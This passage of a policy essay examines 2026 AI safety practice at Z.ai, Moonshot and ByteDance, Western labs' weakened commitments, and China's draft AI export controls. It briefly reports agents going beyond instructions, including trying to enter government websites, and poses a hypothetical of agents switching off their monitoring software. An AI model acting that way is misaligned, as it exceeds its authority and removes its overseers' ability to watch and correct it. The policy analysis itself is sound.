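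Governments may have added some pressure. Trivium China discussed reports from that summer that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls. The Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. There is no public evidence that either government asked for the delay.

Z.ai also had commercial reasons for holding back the model. KrASIA calls cybersecurity a new selling point for it, and announcing that a model is too capable to release immediately is good publicity, although Z.ai's shares closed down 3.6% that day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence, apparently while still withholding the larger model.

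The larger model's licence is less permissive than its predecessor's, which was also MIT. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) notes that some large companies must pass a security review by Z.ai before they offer the model as a service. The Chinese announcement of *GLM-5.3* sets the threshold at $10 billion in annual turnover, so the requirement would not apply to a criminal group running the model on a rented server. The clause mainly affects large cloud companies, which serve many users but also compete with Z.ai's own service, so it could both improve safety and strengthen Z.ai's bargaining position.

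The delay changed Z.ai's release procedure, at least for this model, so Z.ai did more than adopt safety language. The delay's effect on the model is unproven, and Anthropic's results suggest that whatever Z.ai did was not enough.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot announced a more substantial change with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It had found material about hacking in the model's mid-training text and in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

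Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks completed, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that nobody has independently verified the results, and that the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

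Decoupling, or adopting a procedure's form without its substance, is a poor explanation for Moonshot's change. Moonshot says it changed the training data, gave up some capability and measured the loss. A company that only wanted to look cautious could have added a paragraph to its licence. The change also addresses the weakness that CAISI and its British partner found in Kimi K3 in July.

Moonshot's filtering doesn't look much like imitation either. The leading American companies mainly control who can use their strongest cyber models, which Moonshot can't do after publishing weights. It chose filtering, which suits an open model. Filtering for safety was already in the public literature, so Moonshot may have borrowed the general method and applied it to cybersecurity.

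China's published draft of export controls can't have forced Moonshot to filter its data, although Moonshot may have known what was coming. Two Chinese ministries proposed the controls on 16 October, eight days before the announcement. Colville explains that the draft would ban the export of AI that is very successful at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself. Moonshot could hardly have cleaned the data, trained a model with about three trillion parameters and tested it in eight days.

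The draft may have affected the timing of the release, because a model of this size would need an export licence unless it was already in the public domain. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It may have chosen that date regardless of the draft, but the prospect of needing a licence gave it a reason to hurry.

American pressure began earlier. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions "will be on the table", according to Lawfare. Removing hacking data doesn't address that accusation, but Moonshot could reasonably want to give Washington less to complain about.

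Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". As American closed models improve, it could release steadily more dangerous weights and stay within that limit. Someone with the weights might also restore some of the skill lost to filtering by training the model on public material about hacking. Testing how much training that takes would show how much protection the filtering gives.

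### ByteDance's two departments

ByteDance reorganised twice in 2026, and only the second change had much to do with frontier risks. In August it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode describes a group that finds, generates and cleans training data and checks its quality. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and its leader previously ran platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The work described is mostly data supply, although a count of departments with "safety" in their names would include it.

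In October, ByteDance's model laboratory, Seed, told staff that it was forming a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that an existing responsible-AI team and part of the chat team would move into it. The department will write rules for model behaviour, build safety tests and safeguards, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chinese laboratories had mostly handled safety within company-wide compliance, and Seed is reportedly the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate safety department.

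"Preparedness" is also OpenAI's name for its work on severe risks, which suggests imitation. The department's remit is stronger evidence of foreign influence because it includes testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks. Chinese content rules give a developer hardly any reason to run such tests, so the duty to pass a pre-launch assessment can't explain them.

Professional networks probably helped. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui, who came to ByteDance from Google in 2025. Seed plans to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. San Jose is close to the American laboratories, so Seed could recruit people who have done safety work at them. But Wu was not on a safety team at Google, and the department is too new for its hires to have changed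 anything.

ByteDance also has a commercial interest in safety. Seed wrote that safety now helps determine whether a model can be deployed at scale, and recent events support this. IT Home's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* reports the creation of Seed's safety and alignment department alongside two American disclosures. OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations about unexpected behaviour by its agents, and Anthropic had found that its agents tried to enter government websites without being told to. Banks are unlikely to buy agents that might do this. But customers' fears explain Seed's safety work on agents much better than its safety work on nuclear weapons.

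So far, ByteDance has moved staff and made promises. It says its safety team will get computing power comparable to that of its frontier model teams, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. This would be expensive, and it would address a common complaint at Chinese laboratories that they lack the chips for safety testing. Seed also plans to work with independent testers, which a company with something to hide would avoid.

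The reports don't say whether the department can stop a launch. Its head answers to the person responsible for building the models, who would have to choose between heeding a warning and meeting a deadline. A version of Doubao delayed or retrained because of the department's warnings would be much better evidence of its influence than the organisation chart.

### Western companies that weakened their commitments

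Western companies' policies deserve the same scrutiny. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing the collective action problem that a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its competitors continue.

Anthropic's removal of its pause clause is evidence that the clause was more than ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that a company will keep a ceremonial policy, because it brings respect and requires nothing of the company. Deleting a public promise invites criticism, which a company would accept mainly if it believed it might one day have to keep the promise. Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old clause, so removing it changed no visible practice, but it did make a future pause less likely.

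Competition explains the change better than any of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, and it is the reason Anthropic gave. The law may also have contributed. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes ambitious promises legally risky. This can push companies to improve their practice, but they can also comply by promising less. There is no evidence that this legal risk motivated Anthropic, though any company's lawyers would have had to consider it.

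Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. This looks more like adopting a framework without following it, although Meta may have done an assessment privately. Five companies from outside China that signed the Seoul commitments also failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

The agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic seem closer to the problem Bromley and Powell describe, in which an organization follows its procedures but they don't achieve their purpose. Both companies employ safety researchers and test their models extensively, yet their agents still went beyond their instructions. ByteDance could adopt the same procedures fully and sincerely and still have the same failures.

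Seoul's red lines were the main thing missing from the Chinese pledge of 2024. If Western companies drop the commitments attached to their own red lines, Chinese and Western policies will become more alike even if no Chinese company adopts a new safeguard.

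## Is the shared research infrastructure breaking up?

ByteDance plans to hire safety researchers in both Beijing and California. They will find it easier to work together if models and code can move between the two countries, but in 2026 both governments took steps that could restrict that movement. China drafted export controls on its most advanced AI. The United States ordered Anthropic to restrict one of its models and threatened sanctions over distillation. Most of these measures are narrow or unfinished, so their effects on safety practice still largely have to be inferred.

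### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (roughly, "Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one").

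The announcement immediately requires a company to register with the commerce ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. This requirement lasts until the ministries finish revising the catalogue. The company must judge whether its technology is listed, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, which IT Home reprinted. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which might mean publishing a model's weights or sharing code within a company.

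The public consultation closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a Korean law firm's note dated 1 December, says the final scope will follow the comment period. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the controls a proposal. It also describes the consultation as still open, so the firm may have written the note some weeks earlier. The registration duty is in force, but the bans and licences are best treated as a draft.

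### Which models would need a licence

The draft covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training took at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

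Press reports have confused these conditions with another entry on the list. The Straits Times wrote that the draft would restrict models that both were trained on "important data" and contain at least 2 trillion parameters. (Chinese regulators use "important data" for information whose leak could endanger, for example, national security or the economy.) But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Akin, lists training on important data as a separate ground for control. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which both quote or paraphrase the Chinese text closely, also treat the three thresholds as alternatives, so meeting any one is enough. A very large model trained only on public web pages would therefore need a licence.

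The computing threshold doesn't catch any Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, with only some parameters active at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) of text. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would have to train it on

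$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 95 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.75 \times 10^{14}$$

tokens, or about 175 trillion. But the model passes the 2 trillion parameter threshold however much text Alibaba used.

Only four Chinese models had passed that second threshold by October, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi to pass it too, but a developer could choose a design just under 2 trillion.

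The top-ten condition is much vaguer, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. Colville gives the example of DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. The draft also covers technology for speeding up a restricted model, and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was then the most used model on OpenRouter. If officials accept OpenRouter's rankings, software like DeepInfer could need a licence.

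Because the rankings include safety, a Chinese model that came ninth in the world on a respected safety test could need an export licence for that reason alone. This will rarely matter for the largest models, which would probably need a licence anyway, but the rule could also apply to a small, unusually safe model that other developers would benefit from studying.

### What could still leave China

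How a technology leaves China matters as much as what it is.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | No licence needed |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, possibly an automatic one |
| Give a foreign cloud company the unpublished weights of a restricted model | Licence needed |
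| Publish the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Share a model or method that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Export AI that is very good at writing and disguising malicious code | Banned, unless the technology is already public |

The ministry says an automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they report what they are exporting, but no such procedure exists yet for technology. Colville notes that China's automatic licences for importing goods usually take ten working days. Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for exactly that long in August, so the wait would hardly change the pace of open releases. Colville expects the ministry to monitor open-source AI more than obstruct it. However, the ministry would gain the power to delay a release, and its slow handling of rare-earth licences in 2025 badly disrupted foreign supply.

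The draft is more restrictive for work that needs access to a model before launch. Suppose Moonshot wants a British institute to test its next model. The institute could query the model through Moonshot's service without a licence. But to train the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it would need either the unpublished weights or a way to train the model on Moonshot's servers. Sending the weights to Britain would be an export. An automatic licence might cover this as joint research using foreign resources, but the draft was not written with safety testing in mind.

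ByteDance could have a similar problem with its planned safety staff in San Jose. If they study a restricted model on American servers, the company may first need a licence to send them the weights. Having them work remotely on servers in China might avoid this, though the rules on giving foreign staff access to source code are unsettled.

The draft would also control some tools used for safety. Akin lists AI that finds software flaws, which helps defenders repair them before attackers find them. It also lists systems that detect AI-generated content, including deepfakes, with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of AI-generated items caught). A separate entry would ban exports of certain systems for checking the authenticity of data that crosses China's borders. Chinese developers could still publish most restricted tools under an automatic licence, but Akin does not describe that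 option for banned technologies.

Some developers may hurry to publish their weights before the rules become final, because technology that is already public is exempt. That would leave them less time for testing. The draft could therefore make releases less careful for a few months, even if the final version has the opposite effect.

### American restrictions on models

Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that on 12 June the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its closed model Fable 5. The effect of such an order on Chinese developers depends on how long it lasts and whether it covers later models. They could never download Fable 5, so they could lose at most the chance to use it, test it or collect its answers.

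American companies had already limited Chinese access on their own. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. These bans have not fully worked. Anthropic's distillation accusations imply that people in China could get around them, and the Fudan-led team tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro after the models' developers had restricted Chinese users.

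Access bans hinder Chinese safety researchers more than American ones. American evaluators can download Kimi K3 and test it however they like, but Chinese evaluators need an account to study Claude. A complete ban would leave Chinese researchers dependent on what American companies choose to publish about their own models.

The sanctions that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July over distillation could do more damage. In October The Straits Times still described US sanctions on Chinese AI companies as potential. Depending on their terms, sanctions on Moonshot could stop American companies from paying it, helping it test a model or hiring it to fix a fault. They would not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded. American users could then be running a model with a known weakness and have no lawful way to work with Moonshot on fixing it.

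Blocking distillation would probably leave Chinese safety training much as it was, because refusals were not what the alleged campaigns were after.

### People, papers and conferences

Restrictions on researchers began well before those on models. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it linked to China's military modernisation. The two governments let their science and technology agreement lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December, but only for basic research. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the United States defines to include AI, so it offers little protection to joint work on AI safety.

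American universities have also come under more pressure over their Chinese partners. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government (2026) reported in August that the US Defense Department had asked 30 universities for full audits of their work with institutions on its "1286 list". The list names foreign institutions the department considers a risk to American research. Audits don't ban collaboration, but a professor who depends on defence funding has a good reason to avoid a co-author who might prompt one.

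The number of joint papers had stopped growing quickly by then. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 counted AI publications with authors at institutions in both countries. The annual number roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but it grew only 2.1% in the final year, the slowest growth of the period. The pandemic may have contributed, since researchers who can't travel meet fewer new co-authors. The count covers every kind of AI research, so it doesn't show whether safety researchers were affected more or less than others.

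Fewer joint papers would also matter less if Chinese and Western researchers kept reading each other's work. Published papers were enough for DeepSeek to use Anthropic's constitutional method and for Mistral to use GRPO, a Chinese method, without co-authors from the other side. Co-authors mainly pass on what papers leave out, such as which experiments failed.

Conference and journal reviewers can ask for more information before they accept a paper. Reviewers at *Nature*, for example, got DeepSeek to add details about its safety training and tests. NeurIPS is an American organisation and has to obey American sanctions law. If that law stopped it from reviewing papers from some Chinese institutions, their researchers could still post the papers online, but no NeurIPS reviewer could insist that they report a missing safety test.

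New researchers will probably feel visa and funding restrictions more than established ones. Leading Chinese researchers already in America have mostly stayed, while a growing share of younger ones never leave China. Visa rules may be part of the reason, and so may better jobs now available at Chinese companies. Either way, fewer Chinese safety researchers will have worked in an American laboratory, where they could learn how a team decides that a model is too dangerous to launch.

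### When a restriction is a safety measure

The Chinese government defends its draft partly on safety grounds. A ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua said that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. The spokesperson added that controlling this technology would help keep AI under human control. Anthropic gave a similar reason for limiting access to Mythos.

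This argument is strongest for the banned technologies. A model that can write malicious code, escape a test environment and copy itself is dangerous no matter who has it. The same draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, and that ban is a biosafety measure too.

The case for reading the controls as a safety measure is weaker for the rest of the list. An export control doesn't restrict who may use a technology inside China, and this one exempts anything already public, however dangerous. It also covers solar cells. ChinaTalk thinks the entry on frontier models is mainly about protecting intellectual property, though Xi Jinping has said that such protection "weighs on national security", so Chinese officials may not see the two as separate aims. A useful test would be whether the ministry asks for safety results before it grants a licence. Its published explanation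 doesn't mention any, and officials who granted licences automatically without them would learn where a model went but little about what it can do.

The draft may itself be a case of convergence. Its $10^{26}$ threshold also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's law on safety frameworks, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. No Chinese model has reached the threshold, and the parameter count identifies large Chinese models much better, so the drafters more likely borrowed the number than worked it out themselves. But California uses the threshold to help determine which developers must publish a safety framework, while the Chinese draft uses it to help determine which developers need permission to export.

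If the draft becomes law, both governments will restrict some models because of what attackers could do with them. Chinese and American release practices would then become more alike in that respect, but each side would find it harder to get the other's models.

### What a break would do to safety practice

Suppose that in 2027 an American laboratory finds that its agents have learned to switch off their monitoring software, and works out a fix. The effect of a break in shared research infrastructure depends on how much engineers at, say, Z.ai would still learn about the problem and the fix.

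If access to models gets worse but nothing else changes, the laboratory could still publish a paper, and Z.ai could copy the fix within weeks. Z.ai could also keep using everything already public, including DPO, Anthropic's classifier designs, the filtering code from *Deep Ignorance* and Alibaba's guard models. No government can recall these, and using them requires nobody's permission, so the continued spread of old techniques is the easiest outcome to predict.

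If laboratories also stop publishing, Z.ai would have to run into the problem itself. For some problems, such as reward hacking, this would only cause a delay. A monitor that an agent can switch off would also worry customers, so Z.ai would probably look for a fix once its own agents switched one off, although the first incident might affect a customer.

Tests for biological weapons would suffer more, because developers have little commercial reason to build such tests. The American questions in the Shanghai framework would remain available, but they would become less useful as models learned the answers. A team that couldn't get new questions might keep reporting reassuring scores from a test that no longer measured much. Alternatively, Chinese institutes could write their own questions, as Zeng Yi's group has done. Both countries would then test for biological risks, but nobody could compare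 their results.

The two governments could pass on some of the missing information. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and China's commerce ministry said in October that it wanted to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. In the invented case, the laboratory would report the incident to the American government, which would decide whether to tell Beijing, and Beijing would decide whether to tell Z.ai. A short warning could get through this way, perhaps with details that no company would publish. The code for the fix probably would not get through, because it could reveal how the American agents work.

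Governments can also end an official dialogue over an unrelated dispute, whereas a paper on a public website doesn't depend on trade negotiations. So a dialogue looks more useful as an addition to informal contacts than as a replacement for them. Officials can do some things that engineers can't, such as agreeing on whom to call when an agent from one country attacks a network in the other.

Research ties may also form separate groups rather than disappear. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members plan to share tools for testing and monitoring AI agents. The founding partners that Shivam names, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, are not Chinese. China has promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for shared training, technology and rules. If each group mainly tests models with its own tools, practice could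 converge within the groups but diverge between them. However, the alliance says its tools will be open, so a Chinese engineer may be able to download them the day they are released.
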